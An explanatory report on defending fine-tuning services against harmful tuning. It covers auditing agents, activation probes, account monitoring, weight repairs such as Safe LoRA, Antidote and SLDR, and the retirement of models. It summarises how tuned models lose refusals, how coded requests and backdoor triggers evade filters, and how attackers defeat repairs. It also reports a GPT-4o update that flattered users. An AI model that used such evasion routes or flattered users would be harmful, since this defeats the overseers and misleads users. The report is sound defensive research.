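Researchers have got harmful tuned models past the checks that vendors of closed models run. A standard test can miss such models because it uses the same questions for every model, while a tuned copy may misbehave only in situations that its training data prepared it for. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried to solve this by having a language model investigate each tuning job.

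Their auditing agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It could do the following, in any order:

- read individual examples from the customer's file
- get a summary of the whole file
- put the same questions to the original model and the tuned copy
- run a fixed test of 330 harmful requests, or adapt that test to something it had noticed in the file
- write and run short programs

The agent then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight harmful tuned models and five harmless ones, which they had made through OpenAI's tuning service. They ran 20 audits of each model. The table shows how many audits of harmful models raised an alarm when the researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1 or 5 percent of audits of harmless models also did.

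| Tools available to the agent | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading examples only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading examples and questioning both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the fixed test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| The same, but with a test adapted to the file | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The adapted test, file summaries and programs as well | 56.2% | 60.1% |

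At the stricter alarm level, the agent did best when it could use what it found in the file to decide how to test the model. But more tools didn't always help. With the adapted test and summaries but no programs, detection at 1 percent false alarms dropped to 4.2 percent, because some harmless jobs also received very high scores.

File summaries would be particularly useful for the telephone company. One of the eight harmful datasets was 99 percent harmless, so an agent that read only a few examples would usually miss the harmful ones. The agent detected this attack once it could get a summary of the whole file. Bad dialogues are similarly rare in the company's file, at 2 percent, though nobody put them there maliciously. An agent that found them could list them for the company to delete, which would be more helpful than reporting that the chatbot had failed a category.

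A 56.2 percent detection rate is too low for a company to rely on, and even rare false alarms would create a lot of work. If a company ran 10,000 tuning jobs and 20 of them were attacks, then at the rates in this experiment the agent would catch about 11 and miss 9. It would also flag about 100 honest jobs, so only about one alarm in ten would be a real attack. A person would have to review the flagged jobs before the company blocked anyone.

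The 1 percent figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 audits of five harmless models. Some of the false alarms were partly justified, since harmless tuning had weakened the models' refusals. The researchers counted these as errors because they were looking for attacks, but the alarms would be useful to a company that also wanted to catch accidental weakening of refusals.

A lead agent that reviewed ten separate audits before giving its own score detected 49.4 percent of attacks with no false alarms. A single agent with the same two tools, which let it read examples and question both models, detected 5.6 percent. Running ten audits costs more per job, but a host could reserve them for customers who want long jobs or have unusual data.

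The agent needs only the customer's file and the ability to query both models, so a closed vendor gains no advantage here from controlling training. One of the researchers, John Schulman, works at Thinking Machines, though the company's terms don't mention using such an agent on Tinker. The method assumes that the original model is safe. Together AI also tunes models that customers choose from the public repository Hugging Face, and one of those could already have stopped refusing harmful requests. The host would then have to test the tuned copy's safety directly instead of looking only for changes.

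### Reading the model's activations

A test before deployment can't cover every request users will make, so companies also check requests and answers while a model is in use. Most of these checks examine only the text. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) instead examines the model's internal activations. It focuses on tuned models that accept harmful requests in coded text, which the tuned model can decode but an ordinary filter can't.

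Their detector is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and turns it into a probability that the request is harmful:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h_{32}(x) + b\big)$$

$h_{32}(x)$ stands for the activations at layer 32 for the last token of the request $x$, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers found the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ by training the probe on harmless and harmful requests to several tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B. The provider chooses the thresholds, and might refuse requests that score above 0.9 and send those between 0.5 and 0.9 to another check. The probe requires very little extra computing because the model calculates the activations anyway.

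Youstra and colleagues compared the probe with three other monitors on CIFR, a benchmark they built from harmless tuning jobs and seven kinds of coded attack. The probe was trained on four of the codes, though with different requests. Its training data did not include the other three codes, one of which came from a different family.

| Monitor | What it uses | Lowest detection rate for any code | Highest |
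|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Text | 0% | 0.2% |
| A separate Claude model | Text | 45.8% | 100% |
| The tuned model judging its own requests | The tuned model's answer | 87.4% | 99.9% |
| Probe | Activations | 96.8% | 100% |

On average, the probe detected over 99 percent of the harmful requests. It was at least 99.6 percent accurate on every harmless tuning job. The tuned model classified its own requests fairly well, but a company can't rely on it because a customer could also train it to misclassify them.

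A probe trained only on ordinary text did poorly on coded requests, but adding a single family of codes to its training data greatly improved its results on other families. Many separate patterns in the activations could identify harmful requests. The researchers could remove the pattern that a probe had learned, train another probe on what remained, and repeat this about 100 times with almost no loss of accuracy. A probe that relies on only one pattern could therefore miss harmful requests that show up in another.

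The researchers didn't test the probe against a customer who knew about it and trained a model to evade it. Every harmful tuning job in CIFR also taught the model a code, and the benchmark uses harmful requests in plain English only to test models tuned on harmless data. The telephone company's chatbot, by contrast, would have learned from harmful dialogues in plain English, and some of its callers' harmful questions would differ from harmless ones only in whose voicemail the caller wanted to open.

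A company that hosts open-weight models has the access this method needs. Youstra and colleagues built their probe with the published weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 and had no part in training the model. Together AI could do the same for the Llama models on its servers. An OpenAI customer couldn't do this for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI returns only answers, not activations. The main extra burden for a host is that it would have to build and test a probe for each base model in its catalog, while a closed vendor may offer only a few models for tuning.

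### Monitoring accounts

Monitoring an account over time can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes such a system for GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and an organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests receives errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organization loses access to the model. OpenAI may also hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and sends nothing if the answer fails them.

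If the telephone company sent OpenAI a stable, anonymous code for each caller, OpenAI could block a caller who kept making dangerous requests without shutting down the whole chatbot. OpenAI recommends these codes but doesn't require them, and it tells businesses to keep blocked users from opening new accounts.

It isn't clear how much of this protects tuned models. OpenAI describes these controls for GPT-5 onward, but its supervised tuning guide lists only models from the older GPT-4.1 family. The individual blocks currently concern suspicious biological or chemical activity, so they wouldn't stop a caller from getting into someone else's voicemail. OpenAI says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but it describes only the pre-deployment tests in detail.

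Hosts reserve similar powers. Together AI may monitor use of its service and suspend a customer who breaks its terms or creates a credible risk of harm. Thinking Machines can suspend access immediately if a customer violates its use policy or appears to be committing fraud. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in which Fireworks reserves the right to close or suspend an account for any reason, with or without notice. These clauses don't show how closely the companies monitor use or what would lead them to act.

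Privacy promises can make monitoring harder. Customers of Together can choose "zero data retention", which means Together doesn't keep their data or the model's outputs after processing a request. Together could still check each request as it arrives, but to notice a pattern over seven days it would need a record without the content, such as a count of past alarms. Its terms let it use technical data without customer content to watch for abuse. A strict privacy policy doesn't rule out screening, since Azure runs its safety tests without storing the training data for that purpose.

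Thinking Machines Lab also promises not to use customers' content to improve its technology. This protects the callers in the telephone company's transcripts, but it might prevent the lab from training a better screening tool on a file it had caught.

### When the customer takes the model away

Several of these checks are harder to run on Tinker, because customers write their own training code and Thinking Machines may not have a complete file to screen before a job starts. The company's servers still process every batch, so it could screen each one as it arrives. An audit of the whole dataset would have to wait until near the end of the job, and the company would need to keep the batches until then. Limits on the learning rate are also less effective when customers can change the training objective, because a different objective can make the same learning rate move the weights much further.

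The customer can then download the tuned copy. Thinking Machines' terms allow this for the open models it designates, but for its own models only if it agrees. After the download, Thinking Machines can't filter the copy's answers, read its activations or see who is using it, and closing the customer's account has no effect on the copy.

The copy can also reach people who never had an account. Stanford RCpedia presents this as an advantage of Together's service because researchers can share an adapter freely and others can reproduce their results, which they can't do with a model tuned through OpenAI. A fraudster could share an adapter just as easily. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also covers modified versions of the company's own weights, but a policy can't stop a model from answering a prohibited request.

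For a host that allows downloads, the last chance to test the copy, audit the training data and refuse to hand over the result therefore comes just before the download. A host can also delay the download and let the customer use the model on the host's servers first, with filters running. The telephone company might never need its own copy, because it only wants a chatbot that answers callers. Customers who want one, such as researchers or businesses with strict rules about where their data goes, could accept a longer audit in exchange.

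## Repairing a tuned model by editing its weights

If a tuned copy fails its safety test, the host can try to repair it and test it again instead of discarding it. One way is to train the copy on a single refusal, as Zhang and colleagues did. Other methods edit the weights directly to undo some of the changes made by tuning. Nguyen and colleagues point out that many defenses work only with certain tuning settings, whereas a repair made afterward gives the provider more control over the models it releases.

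### Safe LoRA step by step

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, assume that the provider has two versions of the base model, one from before safety training and one from after it. The method needs no training data. For each layer that the job changed, it works like this:

1. Subtract the weights before safety training from the weights after it. The difference, $V$, is the safety direction.
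2. Multiply the layer's tuning update, $\Delta W$, by a matrix $C$ built from $V$, which favors the part of the update that lies along the safety direction.
3. Measure how similar the result is to the original update, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, $\tau$, replace the update with the result. Otherwise leave it alone.

In symbols:

$$V = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert_F}$$

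$$\Delta W \leftarrow C\,\Delta W \quad \text{if} \quad \frac{\langle \Delta W,\ C\,\Delta W \rangle_F}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F\ \lVert C\,\Delta W \rVert_F} < \tau$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers.

Suppose a layer has only two weights, which were (1, 1) before safety training and (5, 4) after it. The safety direction is then (4, 3), which has length 5. With a similarity threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA keeps an update of (2, 1) from a customer's fine-tuning job, because its similarity to the safety direction is 0.98. An update of (−1, 2) has a similarity of only 0.18, so Safe LoRA replaces it with (1.6, 1.2), which points along the safety direction. An exact projection would give a shorter update in the same direction, (0.32, 0.24). Hsu and colleagues tried the exact projection too, but it took about 250 times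 as long to calculate and did slightly worse.

Safe LoRA can also miss an update that undoes safety training. In the example, if the job changed the layer by (−4, −3), the weights would return to their values before safety training, but the similarity would be 1, so Safe LoRA would leave the update alone. The score measures how far an update strays from the line through the safety direction, but not which way the update points along that line. This would matter a great deal if tuning tends to pull a model back toward its pretrained state, as the "elasticity" explanation holds.

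Safe LoRA did well in its inventors' tests. They tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples, and the tuned model failed to refuse 45 percent of harmful requests. Editing seven layers lowered this rate to 9 percent. Tuning had raised the summary score from 34 to 50.7, and editing reduced it only to 49.8. On Llama 3, Safe LoRA cut the rate from 21 to 10 percent, but it had to edit about 35 percent of the layers, compared with 11 percent on Llama 2. When Llama 2 was tuned on the harmless Alpaca data, Safe LoRA cut the rate from 87 to 7 percent, while mixing in a few safety examples left it at 80 percent or more.

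### Who has both versions of a model

Like the hardening method LoX, Safe LoRA normally depends on the developer having published both the base and aligned versions of a model. Hsu and colleagues used both versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and other researchers have done the same with Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 and Qwen3. These families all date from 2025 or earlier, so for a newer model such as Inkling or Ergo, a host has to check whether the developer released both.

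A missing version of the model may not seriously hinder repair. Hsu and colleagues made a substitute for the earlier Llama 2 weights by tuning the finished model on a few harmful examples until it lost its refusals. Repairs based on the substitute worked almost as well as those based on Meta's earlier weights. A host could do the same with any model it can tune.

A closed vendor might still get a better safety direction by subtracting a checkpoint saved just before safety training, instead of the pretrained model, from the finished chat model. $V$ would then contain less of the other things the model learned after pretraining, such as how to hold a conversation. Nobody seems to have tested how much this would help.

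### Deleting weights with Antidote

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, need only the tuned copy and a collection of harmful questions and answers. They run the harmful text through the copy and score every weight by how much it contributes:

$$h_j = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{X \in D} |w_j| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here $w_j$ is a weight, $X_j$ is the input it multiplies, and $D$ is the harmful dataset. Antidote then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. This takes two or three minutes on one H100 chip. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Surgery* that public sources such as BeaverTails contain both harmful answers and refusals, so a host can get suitable text as easily as a closed vendor can if licenses permit.

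In the main test, Huang and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B for 20 epochs on 5,000 examples, 80 percent film reviews and 20 percent harmful. The tuned model gave harmful answers to 79.4 percent of harmful prompts. Antidote reduced this to 64.6 percent, while accuracy on the reviews fell from 95.2 to 93.4 percent. When the task was school math problems, harmful answers fell from 77.8 to 65.3 percent, but accuracy fell by about a quarter, from 21.9 to 16.1 percent. Deleting more weights made the model safer but worse at its task.

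Antidote probably does not find weights specific to harm. When Huang and colleagues scored the weights on harmless text instead, the average rate of harmful answers was 68.5 percent, compared with 67.4 percent when they used harmful text. Much of the effect may therefore come from deleting influential weights of any kind.

One experiment with Antidote comes close to the comparison that matters for closed vendors, because the repair is the same and only the base model differs. Starting from a model hardened with Vaccine lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 63.4 to 61.0 percent, with no loss of accuracy. The gain is small, but Vaccine is one of the weaker hardening methods.

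### Switching a repair on and off with SLDR

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, avoid much of the damage to the customer's task by applying the repair only to suspicious requests:

1. Before any job, strengthen and weaken each layer of the original model in turn by 10 or 20 percent, and count how often it refuses harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "kill time".
2. Choose the layer that most increases refusals when strengthened and the layer that most reduces them.
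3. After the job, train a small adapter on those two layers, using 100 refusals.
4. When a request arrives, compare the model's activations with those for known harmful and known harmless prompts. Switch the adapter on only if the request looks more like the harmful ones.

The tests compared SLDR with several rival repairs on Llama 3.1 8B, which had been tuned on 1,000 examples, 10 percent of them harmful. The table gives the results for film reviews and news articles.

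| Repair | Harmful answers after film reviews (%) | Accuracy on film reviews (%) | Harmful answers after news (%) | Accuracy on news (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 92.4 | 14.3 | 83.0 |
| Antidote | 1.6 | 84.8 | 1.3 | 71.5 |
| One refusal | 3.9 | 90.5 | 4.1 | 76.0 |
| SLDR | 0.0 | 92.4 | 0.1 | 83.0 |

SLDR also reduced harmful answers from 49.4 to 0.1 percent on a Mistral model, which had lost far more of its refusals.

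The switch is the main reason accuracy is preserved. In a larger news task, leaving the adapter on for every request lowered accuracy from 84.3 to 72.7 percent. The choice of layers seems less important than Zhang, Yuan and colleagues suggest. On Mistral, repairing other layers left harmful answers at 0.2 percent, almost the same as with the chosen pair. On Qwen2.5, the rate was 0.9 percent with other layers and 0.2 percent with the chosen pair.

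SLDR did little against disguised requests. When the researchers translated harmful requests into Zulu, the repaired model gave harmful answers to 61.5 percent of them, compared with 66.8 percent without the repair. A host could add other filters, but it shouldn't assume the near-zero figures apply to every kind of request.

### Tests by other researchers

Several teams have tested Safe LoRA independently, with mixed results. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tuned two models on three harmless tasks in turn, which were writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. On Llama 3, Safe LoRA reduced compliance with harmful requests from 38.3 to 20.3 percent, still well above the original model's 5.8 percent. It also raised the refusal rate from 11.1 to 43.7 percent on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original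 model had refused 72.4 percent of these, so Safe LoRA seems to have partly restored the model's old behavior, including its excessive refusals.

On Mistral, compliance with harmful requests rose from 69.6 to 72.4 percent. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a threshold of 0.5 for both models and didn't tune it for either. In a separate run, raising the threshold to 1.0 lowered Mistral's rate from 77.5 to 50.4 percent, about where it had been before any tuning. They didn't measure how well the repaired models did their three tasks, so the effect of such a strong repair on task performance is unknown. A host would have to find a suitable threshold for each model it offers.

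Li and colleagues tried Safe LoRA on models with a backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests that contain a secret trigger. Many attacks still succeeded on every model except Qwen. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the trigger worked every time before and after the repair.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar projection with shrinking the whole update by the same amount. The projection worked better against ordinary attacks, but no better against attackers who had prepared for a repair.

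Antidote has had at least one outside test, in the SLDR experiments. It removed more of the harm than in its inventors' tests but also reduced accuracy more, with an average drop of 7.5 percentage points on film reviews. The two sets of tests used different settings, and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues were promoting a rival method. SLDR dates from October 2026, and no one else appears to have published a test of it yet.

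### Damage outside the chosen layers

Repairs that target particular layers assume that the damage is in those layers. Lee and colleagues tested a related assumption by copying the original model's activations into a damaged model, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored its refusals. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1, refusals returned when the copied layer was at about the middle of the network or later.

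They then repeated the attack with the first 18 layers frozen so that tuning couldn't change them. After tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model still refused almost nothing. The layer where copying activations restored refusals had moved up to around layer 27. Freezing the corresponding layers in five other models also failed.

Freezing did work when there was little harmful data. Llama 3.1 kept nearly all its refusals after five harmful examples, and freezing still worked with ten, but not with 25. The telephone company's 20 bad dialogues fall between ten and 25, so a host couldn't assume that freezing would be enough.

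*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha et al., 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of failure. Tuning restricted to a tiny, randomly chosen part of the space of possible updates still restored harmful behavior in every trial. If a model can learn this behavior in so many ways, guarding or repairing a few of them will often miss the one that a particular tuning job used.

One advantage of repair is that the host can inspect the finished update before deciding what to remove. Lee and colleagues split each update into simple components and deleted the two largest. After a short attack, four models repaired this way refused between 76 and 100 percent of harmful prompts. But when they trained Llama 3.1 for eight epochs instead of three, the repair recovered only about a third of the original refusal rate. An attacker who deliberately spread the update over many components defeated the repair completely.

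They also built a detector to predict from the weights when the repair would fail. It caught only 3 of 14 failures, so a host would need to rerun its safety test after every repair.

Newer methods try to make less drastic edits. *CSULoRA* (2026) weakens the parts of an update that fit poorly with the safety direction instead of discarding them. *HyperSafe* (2026) leaves the tuned weights unchanged and generates a correction from the model's activations when a request arrives.

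### Customers who need fewer refusals

Some customers, such as companies that moderate online forums, tune a model because it refuses too much. Safe LoRA's corrections depend only on the direction in which the weights moved, not on whether the customer wanted the model to lose a particular refusal. The results on Llama 3 suggest that it restores unwanted refusals along with the necessary ones.

SLDR could be even less suitable for a company that moderates forums. Most messages a moderation model reads would look harmful, so the switch would often turn on an adapter trained only to refuse. The host could replace some of the 100 refusals with correct moderation decisions, or skip the repair after checking what the customer does. Either way, a person would have to decide which refusals the fine-tuning job should remove. A closed vendor would have to make the same decision, even though it trained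 the base model.

### Customers who download the copy

Huang and colleagues assume that the tuned model stays on the provider's servers. A customer who downloads it before the repair keeps the damaged version, so a provider that lets customers download checkpoints during fine-tuning would have to repair each one before releasing it.

Repairs also differ in how well they work after a customer downloads the model. Safe LoRA's edit is part of the update. If the update is a LoRA adapter, $BA$, the repaired version is $(CB)A$, an adapter of the same size, so the host can deliver it in the usual format. Antidote's deletions also stay in the weights. But SLDR needs the host's servers to control when its adapter is on, and a customer with the files could leave it off. The host could merge the adapter into the weights, but then every request would use it, and the customer would probably lose some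 accuracy.

Further tuning may undo even a repair that is stored in the weights. A closed-model vendor or a hosting service can repeat the repair after each tuning job on its own servers, but not after a customer has taken the tuned copy elsewhere.

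## Patching, retraining and retiring models after a weakness is found

Repairing one tuned copy doesn't protect other customers who tuned the same base model. If somebody discovers that adding a dozen harmless-looking examples to any training file makes a particular model stop refusing harmful requests, every new fine-tuning job on that model is at risk, and some existing copies may already have the problem. The case for closed vendors relies partly on their ability to fix such a weakness everywhere, but some fixes never reach the copies customers already use.

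### Five responses

From lightest to heaviest, a company can:

1. Ban the accounts of customers who exploit the weakness.
2. Change how it screens training files or tests finished copies.
3. Retest the tuned copies already in use, and repair or disable those that fail.
4. Retrain the base model, or replace it, so that new jobs start from better weights.
5. Withdraw the base model and every copy made from it.

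| Response | Who can do it | Effect on existing tuned copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ban accounts | Any company that runs the service, for its own customers | A banned customer loses access to copies on the company's servers |
| Change the screening or the test | Any company that runs tuning jobs | None, because the change applies to new jobs |
| Retest existing copies | Any company that still holds them | The company can repair or disable those that fail |
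| Retrain or replace the base model | The developer, or anyone with the weights for its own service | None until somebody reruns the job |
| Withdraw the model | A closed vendor, with the help of any cloud partner; a host only on its own machines | Copies on those machines stop working, and downloaded copies keep working |

An open-weight developer that runs no service can only retrain the model and publish the result. As Tse and colleagues point out, the update helps only if the companies and people using the model adopt it.

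The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that whoever hosts a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while an open-weight developer can't guarantee that users will adopt an update. This holds for a model that people use directly and for a new filter on answers, which can cover every copy on a company's servers, fine-tuned or not. But a fix to the base model's weights doesn't reach the fine-tuned copies, even at a closed vendor.

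### When a file that once passed starts to fail

OpenAI's customers have reported changes in what its safety checks accept. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans. When the tuned model failed OpenAI's safety test, the customer repeated an earlier run that had passed, using the same dataset, settings and random seed. The resulting model also failed.

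A forum member whose role is unclear replied that OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again" and that new jobs should work. The reply suggests that OpenAI saw these failures as a fault to correct rather than the intended result of a stricter test.

In other cases, the test itself seems to have broken down. Several customers in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* got a message that the test could not run for categories such as hate. They received the same reply about an update, and when one asked for a change log, the forum member had nothing more to share. A 2026 thread, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, includes a log from a job in which training finished and the platform created the tuned model, but the safety test failed with an internal error on all three attempts. The customer had seen the same failure in three jobs on two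 base models.

Screening of training files also seems to differ between base models. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that OpenAI accepted a file for GPT-3.5 but rejected the same file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 mini and other newer models. The customer had already checked it with OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged nothing even at a very low threshold. Another customer in the thread complained that a dataset they had carefully prepared was blocked a month later.

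These are customers' own accounts, and chance could explain some of the changed results, since Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores vary even when nobody changes the model. The accounts still show how a change in the checks looks to customers. A vendor can alter what passes without changing the base model or announcing anything, and the customer can't easily tell a stricter test from a faulty one.

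None of these customers mentions OpenAI retesting a copy that had already passed. If the telephone company's chatbot had passed an old test that missed its weakness, a stricter test applied only to new fine-tuning jobs wouldn't affect it. Retesting wouldn't take much computing. Running SORRY-Bench's 440 requests on 1,000 tuned copies would produce 440,000 answers, a modest number for a company that serves a popular chatbot. Deciding what to do about the copies that fail is harder, because disabling one interrupts a business that did nothing wrong and whose copy had already passed the earlier test.

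### A better base model and the copies made from the old one

The reliable way to update a fine-tuned copy is to rerun the customer's fine-tuning job on the retrained base model. This requires the original training file, which the customer may have lost or the provider may have deleted. Someone also has to pay for the job and check that the new copy still does its task.

A provider could try a shortcut and add the change from the old job, $\Delta\theta$, to the new weights. If $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ stand for the base model's weights before and after the fix, and $\theta_{\text{copy}}$ for the customer's present copy, the result is

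$$\theta_{\text{new}} + \Delta\theta = \theta_{\text{copy}} + (\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}})$$

Adding $\Delta\theta$ to the new base model's weights takes almost no computing and doesn't require the customer's file. It might work if the developer's fix was a small adjustment to the old weights. But the fine-tuning job fitted $\Delta\theta$ to $\theta_{\text{old}}$, so the more the developer changes, the less likely the result is to work well. If the new model's layers are a different size, the provider can't add the two at all. Even when the addition works, $\Delta\theta$ still contains whatever weakened the refusals, so the provider would have to test the result like any other tuned copy.

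### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and encourage harmful impulses. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn after releasing it and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a fast rollback. The company released the update to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25 and monitored its use over the next two days. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

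OpenAI's checks before the release had missed the problem. Its automated test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update. It found the problem by monitoring how people used the model, which a developer that only publishes weights can't do.

A weakness to harmful fine-tuning would probably take longer to fix than the problem that led OpenAI to roll back GPT-4o. OpenAI could return to an earlier version that it knew was better, but fine-tuning on the same few examples might remove the refusals from every earlier version of a model. The vendor would then have to train a new one. OpenAI rolled back the model in ChatGPT, whereas businesses tune dated versions of GPT-4o, such as one from August 2024, so the rollback presumably didn't change their copies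 and didn't need to.

A government can also force a vendor to withdraw a model. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the US government made Anthropic disable its two most powerful models three days after launch, over a disputed method of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic called the order disproportionate. The case shows that a closed vendor can switch off a model within days. If a model has been published, an order to its developer could stop only the copies that developer controls.

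### How OpenAI retires models

Vendors more often retire a model because it is old, and they usually give customers time to prepare. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants and image generators. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. These periods don't apply if safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. In a version of the policy from August 2026, OpenAI promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases.

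Tuned copies shut down with their base model. A vendor can therefore end all of them on its own servers by withdrawing one model, without finding out which are unsafe. This is an advantage over a published model, but it also ends the safe copies. With six months' notice, the telephone company has time to build a new chatbot, but a weakened chatbot can keep answering callers in the meantime. OpenAI can shorten that period under the safety exception, but it decides when to do so.

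Developers don't always withdraw a model quickly after a weakness becomes public. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned copies of the model to shut down on October 23, 2026, about three years later, as part of a general retirement of old models. OpenAI may have improved its screening and tests enough to think earlier withdrawal unnecessary, but those improvements wouldn't have changed copies that customers had already made.

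The remaining models that customers can tune will soon be retired too. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions would shut down on January 14, 2027. Three months' notice is shorter than usual for generally available models, which these appear to be, and OpenAI gives no reason for it in its list of retirements. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, so a retired closed model may still be running.

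#### The end of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026 and to inactive customers in July. It will stop accepting new jobs from all customers on January 6, 2027, and won't add new models to the service before then.

OpenAI's stated reasons were commercial and technical. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email to developers saying that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. Writing a good prompt had become cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, so OpenAI was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning. None of the reasons Sawers quotes concerns safety.

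Once OpenAI's fine-tuning service stops taking jobs, customers can't use it to create new copies with weakened safety, but they also can't replace a flawed copy by tuning a better base model. A copy of GPT-4.1 mini that a customer makes in the first days of January will work for little more than a week before its base model shuts down. One customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* asked whether the money and computing spent on a tuned model would be wasted.

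If the telephone company had built its chatbot on GPT-4.1 mini, it would have to move to an untuned model, such as the GPT-6 Luna that OpenAI recommends, or find another provider. An untuned model would have all its original refusals, so moving to one would also solve the company's safety problem. Tuning another provider's model on the same 1,000 dialogues could bring the problem back. According to Sawers, as of May 2026 businesses could still tune Google's Gemini through Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's.

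#### Longer support on Azure

A cloud partner may keep a model running after its developer has retired it. In May 2025, Microsoft gave Azure customers an extra 12 months to use tuned copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after the base models are retired, as davevoutila announced in *What's new in Azure AI Foundry Fine Tuning* (2025). The extra time is free and automatic, and customers can deploy their copies in new regions during it. Microsoft offered the extension because some customers lacked the time to retrain and test their models before the retirement date.

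This policy is sensible for ordinary retirement, but after a serious weakness is found, OpenAI and Microsoft would have to agree on an earlier retirement date. Otherwise, the same flawed copies could stop running on OpenAI's servers but keep running on Azure for another year.

### Microsoft's retraining of DeepSeek R1

A company that hosts another developer's model can sometimes change its weights, as Microsoft did in 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had published that January. Microsoft trained R1 further and released the result as MAI-DS-R1. It wanted the model to answer questions on topics that R1 avoided, such as some aspects of Chinese politics, and to give fewer harmful answers.

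Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes training on about 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public dataset, and about 350,000 more that Microsoft developed in several languages on topics where people had reported bias. R1 itself wrote the reasoning and final answers for these examples. Microsoft then compared the new model with R1 and R1-1776, a version of R1 that the AI search company Perplexity had retrained to answer blocked questions.

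| Test | DeepSeek R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked questions answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled in the final answer | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled in the written reasoning | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 53.1% | 48.4% | 63.2% |

Microsoft more than halved the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, without reducing its general ability. But some of the 320 requests in the safety test asked for copyrighted text rather than dangerous help. The rate fell from 75 to 26 percent on those requests, which account for about half of the overall improvement, judging by Microsoft's figures. It fell only from 52 to 38 percent on requests about cybercrime.

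A host that retrains a model to fix one problem can make another slightly worse. Perplexity's retrained version answered nearly all the blocked questions but gave slightly more harmful final answers than the original.

Microsoft's model page doesn't give the cost of the training. The dataset was small by pretraining standards. If the 460,000 examples averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass would cover 460 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what each Deep Ignorance model was trained on. But R1 has 671 billion parameters, so each token takes much more computing than in those small models, and just loading R1 for training requires a large cluster. Paying staff to write and check the 350,000 new examples may have cost more than the chips.

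Microsoft didn't report testing whether MAI-DS-R1 keeps its refusals after further fine-tuning, so the project shows that a host can replace a flawed base model but not that it can harden one against such tuning.

### What a host can't do and what it would rather not do

An ordinary host cannot filter the pretraining data, use the developer's private safety examples or recall copies from other people's machines. Almost every other limit that people call "fixed weights" comes from a lack of permission, money or demand.

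Licenses vary, so a host would have to check the terms of each model in its catalog. Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 under the MIT license, which lets others modify and sell the model. A license that forbids changes would make retraining unlawful, but it wouldn't make it technically harder.

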